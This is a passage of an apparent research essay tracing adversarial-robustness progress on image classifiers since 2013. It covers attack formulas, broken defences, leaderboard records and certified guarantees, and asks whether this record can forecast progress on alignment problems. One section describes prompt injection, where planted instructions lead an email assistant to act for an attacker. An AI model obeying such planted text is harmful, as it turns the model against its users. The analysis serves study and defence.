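# What a decade of slow progress on adversarial robustness says about forecasting the solution of alignment problems

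## What is adversarial robustness, and what would it mean to solve it?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give the right answer on an input that someone has altered to make the model fail. Such an input is called an adversarial example. The best-known one is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. The researchers, who worked at Google, shifted the photograph's colour values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, far too little for a person to notice. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. These percentages are from the caption of a reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

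Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had reported the discovery a year earlier, in December 2013, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which introduced the term "adversarial examples". They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and used a standard optimisation routine to search for the smallest change that would produce that label. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. One figure shows unrelated photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich" after changes averaging 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

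Random noise harms accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Of the digits altered to fool one network, 20.3% also fooled a smaller one, while larger random noise never fooled the smaller network. This suggests that the flaw is not peculiar to one training run.

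Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation that needs only arithmetic. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose there are n input values, the weights have average size m, and an attacker may move each value by ε. If the attacker moves every value in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε × m × n. A small colour image has 3,072 values, so with ε at 0.03 the total shifts by about 92m, although no single value has moved visibly. Random nudges of the same size mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but the Google group argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient of the network's error in place of the weights:

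change = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J measures how wrong the output is, θ stands for the network's parameters, x for the image and y for its correct label. The formula needs one gradient calculation per image, so it took little compute to attack images during training and train on the results. This method is now called adversarial training. On handwritten digits, adversarial training cut the network's error rate under this attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

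Many accounts date the field from the work on deep image classifiers in 2013 and 2014. Biggio and Roli (2017) call this a misconception in *Wild Patterns*, because Dalvi and colleagues had already shown in 2004 that a few changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. The number of years without a solution therefore depends on which problem is being counted. The count starts in 2013 or 2014 for deep image classifiers, and about a decade earlier for learned classifiers in general.

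### What the attacker may change

An attacker with no limits could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the right answer. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without one, a claimed defence is either impossible or trivial to refute. They advise assuming that the attacker knows the model's full inner workings, the "white-box" setting. Cryptographers make the same assumption about their algorithms because algorithms rarely stay secret.

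Researchers usually limit the attacker by capping the distance between the original image and the altered one. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Two collections of photographs recur in this research. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, and 10,000 of those images are set aside for testing. ImageNet is far larger. The version used for its recognition contest has 1,281,167 training images, according to ImageNet, and 50,000 validation images across a thousand categories.

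On CIFAR-10, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move all 3,072 values at once by up to 8 steps each, up or down. The usual L2 budget is 0.5, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. An attacker could use it all to move one value through half its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over two steps. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted both budgets for a public leaderboard of image classifiers, together with a tighter L-infinity budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. Researchers had settled on limits of this size because changes within them should not change the true label.

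Real attackers have no reason to respect such limits, and researchers who use the limits know this. Carlini and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that a model that fails against small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, though resisting the small changes doesn't guarantee that it will resist anything else. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to such changes a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved.

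### How to measure robustness

Ordinary accuracy is an average-case measure: show the model typical images and count the correct answers. Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure. An image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every change that the threat model allows:

robust accuracy = (test images classified correctly under every allowed change) ÷ (all test images)

Random sampling does not measure this number. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, while an attacker searching for one may find it immediately. There are also far too many allowed changes to test them all. Croce and colleagues note that exact calculation is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible as the size grows) even for a single-layer network. Researchers instead approximate the number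 from two directions, by attacking the system and by proving guarantees about it.

Take a classifier and ten test images.

| Images | No attack | Best attack tried | Attempted proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | – | – |
| 3 | right | succeeds | – |
| 2 | right | fails | fails |
| 4 | right | fails | succeeds |

The model labels nine of the ten images correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 90%. Six images survive the attack, so its empirical robustness is 60%. For four of those six, a proof shows that no allowed change can alter the correct answer, so its certified robustness is 40%. The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60% because the other two images have been neither broken nor proven safe. Li, Xie and Li (2020) stress in *SoK* that when a proof fails, the image may be vulnerable, or the proof method may be too loose to show that it is safe. If a better attack breaks one of the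 two images and a tighter proof covers the other, both measures become 50%, which is then the model's true robust accuracy.

For a fixed model, better attacks can only lower the empirical robustness score, and better proofs can only raise the certified one. A published empirical score may therefore turn out to be too high, while a certified score remains a valid lower bound. The 17.9% error rate from 2014, for example, measured resistance to only one quick attack. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) lists training against that attack among the defences that stronger attacks later defeated. It gives the resulting arms race as the reason to want certificates, which hold against all attacks of a stated class, including ones not yet invented.

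### Alignment, and forecasting from past cases

Alignment is the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. An alignment subproblem is one research problem within that task, such as detecting when a model is deceiving the people who oversee it.

The weakness that doctored photographs exploit could also matter for alignment. Suppose an AI system uses a learned function to judge whether an action is good, and the function is right on almost all ordinary inputs. If the system searches a huge space for the action with the highest score, it may land on one of the rare inputs where the function is wrong, which has the same effect as a deliberate attack. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument and recalls a dispute from 2018, when the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named the difficulty of robust machine learning as one of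 two critical points on which he and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed. Nicholas Carlini, whose attacks have broken many published defences, has since presented the history of adversarial robustness to alignment researchers as a warning.

Using that history in a forecast requires two more terms. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in a set of past cases, and that set is the reference class. Suppose a commuter wants to know whether the 8:15 train will be late on a snowy Monday. It was late on 10 of the last 100 weekdays, a base rate of 10%, and on 4 of the last 8 snowy days, a base rate of 50%. The snowy days are more like this Monday, but there are only eight of them, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which class to use.

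Forecasting the solution to an alignment subproblem is harder than this because there are no earlier solutions to the same subproblem to count, so a forecaster has to use other problems as reference cases. Adversarial robustness is a tempting choice because it has an exact definition and a public leaderboard.

### Four meanings of "solved"

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes robust machine learning as "an active research area, not a crisp problem statement" that one could declare solved or unsolved. That seems right for the general goal but too strong for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, which is about as crisp as problems in machine learning get. Even there, "solved" could mean that the benchmark has reached its ceiling, that a proof covers the case, that the practical risk has become manageable, or that someone has shown the goal to be impossible and replaced it with another.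 A forecast is hard to score if it doesn't specify which meaning it uses.

The highest achievable score on the benchmark is probably below 100%. The leaderboard, RobustBench, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% on CIFAR-10, where the best models score about 100% without an attack. They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their model. They estimated that human accuracy under the attack would level off near 90%, because in roughly a tenth of cases the alteration had changed what the picture appeared to show. For example, one test image labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse. The study was small, so 90% is a rough figure, but it suggests that a model at 74% is much closer to the human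 level than to a perfect score.

If a proof certifies a model's prediction on an image against changes of up to 8/255, no attack within that limit can succeed on that image, including attacks not yet invented. The proof doesn't cover a change of 9/255 or a slight rotation of the image. Even if every image in a test set is certified, the system's users can still be exposed to attackers who make larger or different changes.

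Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that attackers usually don't have to keep their changes imperceptible. One of their examples is a pirate who wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, and viewers will put up with it. A filter with a perfect score against pixel changes of up to 8/255 would therefore not stop the stream.

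Practical risk can also fall while the underlying weakness remains. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes this approach to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read. Programmers can properly prevent SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles commands into a database query. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from December 2025, advises against hoping for a comparable fix and recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks. A language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quoted the post's author as saying that the risk must be managed "through careful design, build, and operation". An email assistant with no power to make payments, for instance, cannot send an attacker money, even if it easily follows planted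 instructions. By this standard, a problem can count as solved for one use of a model and unsolved for another use of the same model.

Some problems are settled by a proof that they have no solution. Geometers stopped looking for a way to trisect every angle with compass and straightedge after Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that none exists. Bartoldson and colleagues reach a similar but weaker conclusion about CIFAR-10. They project that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% even with larger models and more data, and they call perfect robustness impossible under the present rules. They propose counting an attack only if the altered image still fits its original label. Their evidence is an extrapolated curve and a small human study, which fall well short of a proof, but the proposed rule is hard to argue with. If a tenth of the altered images no longer match their labels, a network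 can score above 90% only by giving some of them labels that people would reject, which was never the goal.

Does the record of work on adversarial robustness since 2014 give a sound base rate for predicting whether, or when, researchers will solve the open problems of AI alignment? If so, which of these four meanings of "solved" does the base rate apply to?

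## How far has resistance to known attacks improved since 2014?

When an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, an ordinary network misclassifies every CIFAR-10 test image, while the best defended network classifies 73.71% of them correctly. This improvement can be dated reliably only from 2017 onwards, because the high scores researchers published earlier were for defences that failed when properly attacked.

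### Why the early scores make no usable curve

Early in 2018, a defence called thermometer encoding had a published robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10, at a budget just under 8/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) cut that to 30% with a better attack. No model on the public leaderboard has reached 80% since, so a chart that used the original figure would wrongly show the field going backwards.

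Strong attacks usually follow the gradient, which shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error. A defence can spoil the gradient without curing the weakness. The attack then loses its way, and the defence looks strong. Athalye and colleagues called this problem "obfuscated gradients". They looked for it in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The nine came with claims of resistance to an attacker who knows the whole model, and without proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly, within the limits that the original papers had set. Some of the results were:

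| Defence | Images | Published robust accuracy | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Transformations such as image compression | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. Because a small change of colour usually leaves the row the same, an attacker can't use the gradient to work out how to change the image. Athalye and colleagues ran each image forward through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were smooth. This made each step slightly inaccurate, but the attack still succeeded after many steps.

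PixelDefend and the image transformations clean up a picture before the network classifies it. Call the clean-up g and the network f. Because g barely alters an ordinary picture, g(x) ≈ x, and an attacker can leave it out when calculating the gradient at the current image x̂:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at g(x̂)

Random resizing's inventors had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues defeated the defense by averaging the gradient over a sample of those choices at each step.

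In the thermometer paper's own tests, the defence scored 80% against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but only 67% against images that fooled a different model. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker weaker, so the full-knowledge attack must have been flawed.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the detection methods they examined, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry chose thirteen defences from the previous two years and broke all of them.

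Carlini (2020) had expected the answer to his title, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, to be "undeniably". Testing had improved, and the researchers in ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, one designed against their particular defence. But their attacks were too weak, and the defences failed in much the same way as those of 2018. Some of the papers even included long arguments that obfuscated gradients were not the explanation. Carlini partly blamed incentives, because someone who spends six months building a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

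The team picked the thirteen defences because they looked interesting, not at random, so 13 out of 13 is not an estimate of how often defences fail. But RobustBench, a public leaderboard, includes some equally bad cases from the same period. Two defences from selective conferences, ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020, have robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%.

### How adversarial training works

Two of the nine defences from 2018 did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Madry and colleagues, introduced the stronger one. Athalye and colleagues measured that defence's robust accuracy at 47% and could not refute the paper's claims. Almost every later record on CIFAR-10 builds on this method.

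It treats training as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network and L is its error, while x, y and θ mean the same as in the 2014 formula. The change δ may move each colour value by at most 8/255. The inner maximum represents the attacker looking for the change that raises the error most, and the outer minimum represents the trainer looking for parameters that keep the error small even under that change.

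Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with a short attack called projected gradient descent:

δ ← clip(δ + α × sign(∇L), −8/255, 8/255)

Each pass moves every colour value by a small step α in the direction that raises the error. Clipping then pulls any value past the limit back to it. With one pass, the method is essentially the quick attack from 2014. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten passes with steps of 2/255, which are typical settings.

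For example, the attack can change a colour value stored as 120 to anything from 112 to 128. It begins with a random change within those limits, say +3, which gives 123. If the gradient shows that a higher value would increase the network's error, the first step moves the value to 125 and the second to 127. The third would reach 129, so clipping holds it at 128. If the gradient later changes direction, the value moves back down. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, enough to cross the whole permitted range. The attack adjusts the other 3,071 values in the image at the same time.

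The network then classifies the altered image, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, as it would with an ordinary photograph. This changes the network slightly, so the attack has to start again for the next batch of images. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, each of these training steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The trained network has no special component to confuse an attacker, so its gradients stay informative, which probably explains why its scores have held up so well. But Athalye and colleagues cautioned that training only on changes within an L-infinity bound gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

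### What AutoAttack standardised, and what it can miss

Madry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% under newer attacks, about three points below the 2018 measurement. Until 2020, research teams chose their own attack settings, and a defence could look better because its inventors had stopped the attack too early. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, released that year, has no settings to tune. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool.

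*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists the four attacks in AutoAttack. An image counts as robustly classified only if the model labels it correctly under all four. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step sizes automatically, and each uses a different measure of error. FAB searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, makes random changes and keeps those that help.

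*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) points out that combining different attacks makes inflated scores less likely, because spoiled gradients do not stop Square Attack. The extra attacks may add nothing against a sound defence. On the small networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), FAB and Square Attack found no failures that the two gradient attacks had missed.

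But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, and a new defence can have a quirk that none of them handles well. A good example is the defence proposed in *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). It is added to a network after adversarial training, and it replaces any internal signal close to its usual average with the average itself. The idea is that these small variations carry little useful information but attackers can exploit them. Adding MeanSparse to the leading CIFAR-10 model of the time raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, a new record.

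The replacement also makes the gradient zero for signals near the average. This would have interfered with training, so Amini and colleagues added the component afterwards. A zero gradient also interferes with attacks. When evaluators calculated the gradient with a smooth substitute, the remedy that Athalye and colleagues had published in 2018, accuracy fell to 68.94%, which is lower than the original model's score without MeanSparse. The same thing happened with a later, stronger model. MeanSparse raised its AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%, but the better attack lowered it to 73.10%.

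RobustBench lists other defences whose AutoAttack scores overstated their robustness. A 2021 defence with a neural ODE component scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% once evaluators also tried images made to fool the model it was built on. The score for a defence called k-winners-take-all fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leaderboard flags AutoAttack scores that may be unreliable, including those of both these models but not MeanSparse's.

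For this reason RobustBench also has a "best known" column, which gives the lowest score from any credible attack. A history of progress should use this column. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the AutoAttack column instead, and so named MeanSparse, at 75.28%, as the most robust CIFAR-10 model. The two columns barely differ for plain adversarially trained networks. Among the record-setting models below, the largest gap is 0.02 points, or two images out of 10,000.

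### The CIFAR-10 record since 2017

The next large step after Madry and colleagues' work was TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on attacked images against accuracy on ordinary ones. Carmon and colleagues then added unlabelled photographs to the training data. Gowal and colleagues explored how much larger networks and better settings could improve the method, and Rebuffi and colleagues improved how training images are varied. Zekai Wang and colleagues trained on 50 million synthetic images from a better image generator. Peng and colleagues used the same number of synthetic images and redesigned the network. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images and a larger network.

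The accuracies in the table below are from the April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, and the robust accuracies come from its "best known" column. The table's last column divides each gain by the time between first postings.

| Work | First posted | Venue | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Points per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | – | – | 94.78% | 0% | – |
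| Madry and colleagues | June 2017 | ICLR 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | – |
| TRADES | January 2019 | ICML 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 5.7 |
| Carmon and colleagues | May 2019 | NeurIPS 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 19.4 |
| Gowal and colleagues | October 2020 | preprint | 91.10% | 65.87% | 4.5 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | March 2021 | preprint | 92.23% | 66.56% | 1.7 |
| Zekai Wang and colleagues | February 2023 | ICML 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 2.2 |
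| Peng and colleagues | August 2023 | BMVC 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 0.8 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | April 2024 | ICML 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 4.0 |
| No new record | to April 2026 | – | – | 73.71% | 0 |

The table leaves out a few smaller steps, such as a 60.04% result from NeurIPS 2020. TRADES was tested at a very slightly easier perturbation limit of about 7.9/255. The first row doesn't give a rate of improvement for the years before 2017, because the record goes from nothing to 44% with no trustworthy measurements in between.

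The current record-holder correctly classifies 9,368 of the 10,000 test images without an attack and 7,371 under attack. An attacker can therefore make it misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right.

The yearly rates vary widely because new records come at irregular intervals. The rate of 19.4 points a year for Carmon and colleagues comes from a gain of 6.45 points in four months. Longer periods are more informative. From June 2017 to October 2020 the record rose by 21.83 points, or 6.5 a year. From October 2020 to April 2024 it rose by 7.84 points, or 2.2 a year, and after that it did not change.

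Dating the papers by conference instead of first posting makes the slowdown look sharper. It moves Madry and colleagues' result from June 2017 to spring 2018, which raises the calculated early pace to about 9 points a year. First postings are the better guide because other researchers could use a method as soon as it was public.

A bigger complication is the training data. Some of the record-setting teams, including Carmon, Gowal and Rebuffi and their colleagues, used additional real photographs from outside CIFAR-10. RobustBench marks such models separately, and it does not count synthetic images as extra data. Gowal and colleagues' best model without extra photographs scored 57.14%, almost nine points below their record. With those models removed, the history looks different:

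| Period | All models | Models without extra real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to October 2020 | 44.04% to 65.87% (6.5 points a year) | 44.04% to 57.14% (3.9 points a year) |
| October 2020 to April 2024 | 65.87% to 73.71% (2.2 points a year) | 57.14% to 73.71% (4.7 points a year) |
| April 2024 to April 2026 | no change | no change |

In this second series, progress sped up slightly after 2020, largely because researchers learned to train on synthetic images. Rebuffi and colleagues had reached 64.58% by March 2021 using a million of them. Extra photographs had given the overall record an early boost, and some of the later work went into matching that boost without them. Neither series is more correct than the other, but the slowdown from 6.5 to 2.2 points a year depends on mixing the two kinds of model.

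### CIFAR-100, ImageNet and an unlisted claim

CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, and scores at 8/255 are much lower. According to RobustBench, Gowal and colleagues reached 36.88% in October 2020 and Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 42.66% in February 2023, a gain of about 2.5 points a year. The 2023 result was still the record in April 2026. MeanSparse again has a higher AutoAttack score, 44.78%, but under the better attack it drops to 42.25%, again below the leader.

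On ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255, Bunzel reports a highest AutoAttack score of 62.12%. This score also comes from a MeanSparse model, so it may well be a few points too high. The best score before MeanSparse was 59.56%, which Amini and colleagues cite from the June 2024 leaderboard, so 59% to 62% seems a fair estimate. These figures are not comparable with the CIFAR figures, because the limit on ImageNet is half as large.

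Making these models robust also lowers their accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel compared the ten most robust models on each benchmark with the best ordinary classifier. Without an attack, the robust models' accuracy was on average 5.85 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, 13.06 lower on ImageNet and 21.21 lower on CIFAR-100.

At least one newer paper reports a CIFAR-10 score above the record. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, June 2026) replaces the final stage of Bartoldson and colleagues' network and reports a robust accuracy of 76.4%. An ordinary final stage multiplies the network's internal signals by a set of weights for each class and picks the class with the highest total. The replacement measures how far the signals are from a typical example of each class, and it works out those typical examples partly from the other images the network is processing at the same time.

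There are good reasons not to count this as a record yet. The new stage obfuscates gradients, as the paper acknowledges, so standard AutoAttack would overstate its robustness. Wang therefore designed an adaptive test that attacks two stand-in models and then adds Square Attack. This is a more serious effort than most of the evaluations from 2018. But it leaves out FAB, and the unmodified network scores 74.1% under it, compared with 73.71% on the leaderboard, so the test is probably a little weak. The claimed gain is 2.3 points, and MeanSparse's apparent gain of 1.6 points on the same network vanished when other people attacked it. The replacement also lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 93.7% to 91.9%. If the 76.4% survives an independent attack, it will be a real advance, but the record of earlier defences with obfuscated gradients is not encouraging.

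### Is "stalled" a fair description?

The CIFAR-10 record stalled between April 2024 and April 2026, but it had risen by almost 30 points in the seven years before that.

Even the earlier slowdown looks milder if the goal is the level people could reach rather than 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues roughly estimate that level at 90%. The gap to 90% shrank from 46 points in June 2017 to 24 in October 2020 and 16 in April 2024. Researchers closed nearly half of the gap in the first 40 months and about a third of the remainder in the next 42. This slowdown is smaller than the threefold drop in points gained per year.

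The lack of a new record since April 2024 is harder to interpret because new entries stopped too. RobustBench lists 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 at this limit. By their listed dates, 25 are from 2020, 23 from 2021, 17 from 2022, 4 from 2023, 10 from 2024, and none from 2025 or 2026. Two years without a new record are therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than they would be if many new models had been entered.

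Researchers still use the benchmark, but many have other aims. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, from November 2026, is about making adversarial training reliable with little computation. Its method reaches 50.45% under AutoAttack with a small network, half a point better than the best earlier fast method. *Robust Alignment* (2026) is about improving the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy, also with small networks. In its comparison, a method from 2020 scores 50.09% and one from 2023 scores 49.40% on the same small network, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better methods alone will raise the record.

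The evidence for a real stall is stronger on CIFAR-100. The record for robust accuracy there is more than three years old, and although the April 2026 list includes eight models dated 2024, none of them beat it. Some of them did improve on the record-holder in another way. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has a robust accuracy of 41.80%, less than a point below the record, and scores 83.08% on unattacked images, against 75.22% for the record-holder. A chart of record robust accuracy leaves out this large practical gain.

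## How far have mathematical guarantees of robustness come?

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the best certified network is provably correct on about 42% of the test images. The network that scores best in attack tests classifies 73.71% correctly within the same limit. Guarantees against smaller changes have improved faster and were still improving in 2026.

Researchers have three main ways of producing such proofs, or certificates.

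### Propagating bounds through the network

Interval bound propagation starts from the range over which an attacker can vary each colour value. It uses these ranges to calculate the possible outputs of every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the final scores. If the score for "horse" must lie between 2.1 and 3.0, and no other class can score above 1.8, the network will choose "horse" whatever the attacker does. If another class might score as high as 2.3, the proof fails.

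The ranges that interval arithmetic gives are often far too wide. Suppose two units both pass on the same colour value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a unit in the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two inputs as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up with every layer.

Linear bounds avoid this error by keeping each signal as an expression in the original input x, so that x − x cancels. They still have to approximate the nonlinear parts of the network. In most of these networks, those parts are ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. The method encloses each unit's bend at 0 between straight lines. The strongest verification programs then split the hard cases in two, one where a unit's input is negative and one where it is positive, because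 the unit is exactly linear in each. Each split can double the number of cases, so the running time can grow exponentially.

In 2018 Wong and Kolter trained a network on bounds of this kind and proved that its error rate on handwritten digits would stay below 5.8% if each pixel changed by up to 0.1. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) certified 98.53% of the digits at the same limit, which means an error rate of at most 1.47%.

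Networks have to be trained for certification, because verifiers can prove very little about ordinary adversarially trained ones. Melis and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that kept 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Their verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and certified none of the first ten. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tried the first 500 images on a similar network and also certified none.

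Certified training therefore puts the bounds into the training objective. A typical recent version mixes two errors:

loss = (1 − α) × (error on an attacked image) + α × (error at the worst point the intervals allow)

A larger α makes the network easier to verify but usually lowers its accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Surprisingly, training with the loose interval bounds tends to produce better networks than training with tighter linear bounds. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth and therefore harder to minimise.

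### Limiting how fast the output can change

A network's Lipschitz constant, L, is the most by which it can magnify a change. If the input moves a distance d, the scores move by at most L × d. For L2 distance, the top score's lead over the runner-up then gives a certified radius:

R = (top score − second score) ÷ (√2 × L)

The √2 is there because a change to the input can lower the top score and raise the second at the same time. With L = 1 and scores of 0.7 and 0.2, no change shorter than about 0.35 can alter the answer. The calculation needs only one run of the network, which *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) presents as the method's main attraction.

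A small L is hard to get. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a safe upper limit on L, but the limit can grow quickly with depth. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the limit is 1,024, and the certificate shrinks to almost nothing. Designers instead build layers that cannot magnify a change. Many use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a signal without stretching it. L is then at most 1 at any depth, and training has to push the scores apart.

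Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with a CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network gave the right class a lead of 10.2, but that lead fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. A large lead is therefore evidence of robustness only if L is known. Standard attention layers, the central component of language models, have no finite L. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

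### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the class that wins most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard certificate in 2019:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified L2 radius, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value. A noisy copy is classified as the winning class with probability p_A and as the runner-up with probability p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 99% of the area under the curve lies to the left of 2.326, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and, by symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326.

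With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. An attacker limited to that radius could change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 5 on the 0–255 scale.

Brau and colleagues derive the formula from a Lipschitz limit. Moving the image a distance d lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most d/σ each. This limit depends only on the noise, so it holds however erratic the underlying classifier is. In the example, the two values start 4.652 apart and the gap shrinks by at most 2d/σ, so they cannot meet before d reaches 1.16.

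Nobody knows p_A exactly, so the program estimates it by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to choose the class and 10,000 more to find a lower limit on p_A, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 are assigned that class, the limit is about 0.9993 and the radius is 3.2σ. More noise would extend the radius but make the pictures harder to recognise. Many recent systems therefore clean each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, before passing it to an ordinary classifier.

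### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L-infinity 8/255

CROWN-IBP (2020) trains networks on a mixture of interval and linear bounds. SortNet uses a special architecture whose Lipschitz constant L is 1 for L-infinity distance. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues retrained SortNet with up to 10 million generated images in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023). The two 2026 entries use ordinary ReLU networks.

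| Work | Date | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | ICLR 2020 | 44.73% | 32.24% |
| SortNet | 2022 | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| Altstidl and colleagues | May 2023 | 54.75% | 41.78% |
| De Palma | February 2026 | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| Melis and colleagues | June 2026 | 53.69% | 35.84% |

The record rose by 9.5 points in about three years and then stopped rising. Melis and colleagues' comparison from June 2026 includes no result above SortNet's original 40.39%.

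Results are worse for ReLU networks. Plain interval training reaches 35.28% certified accuracy with modern settings, so all the later refinements have added about half a point. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this budget. These refinements helped much more at 2/255, where plain interval training reaches 55.99% and Melis and colleagues' method 65.08%.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at L2 36/255

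This budget is small. An attacker could move one colour value by 36 steps, or every value by about two-thirds of a step. The budget is also less than a third of 0.5, the standard L2 budget for attack tests.

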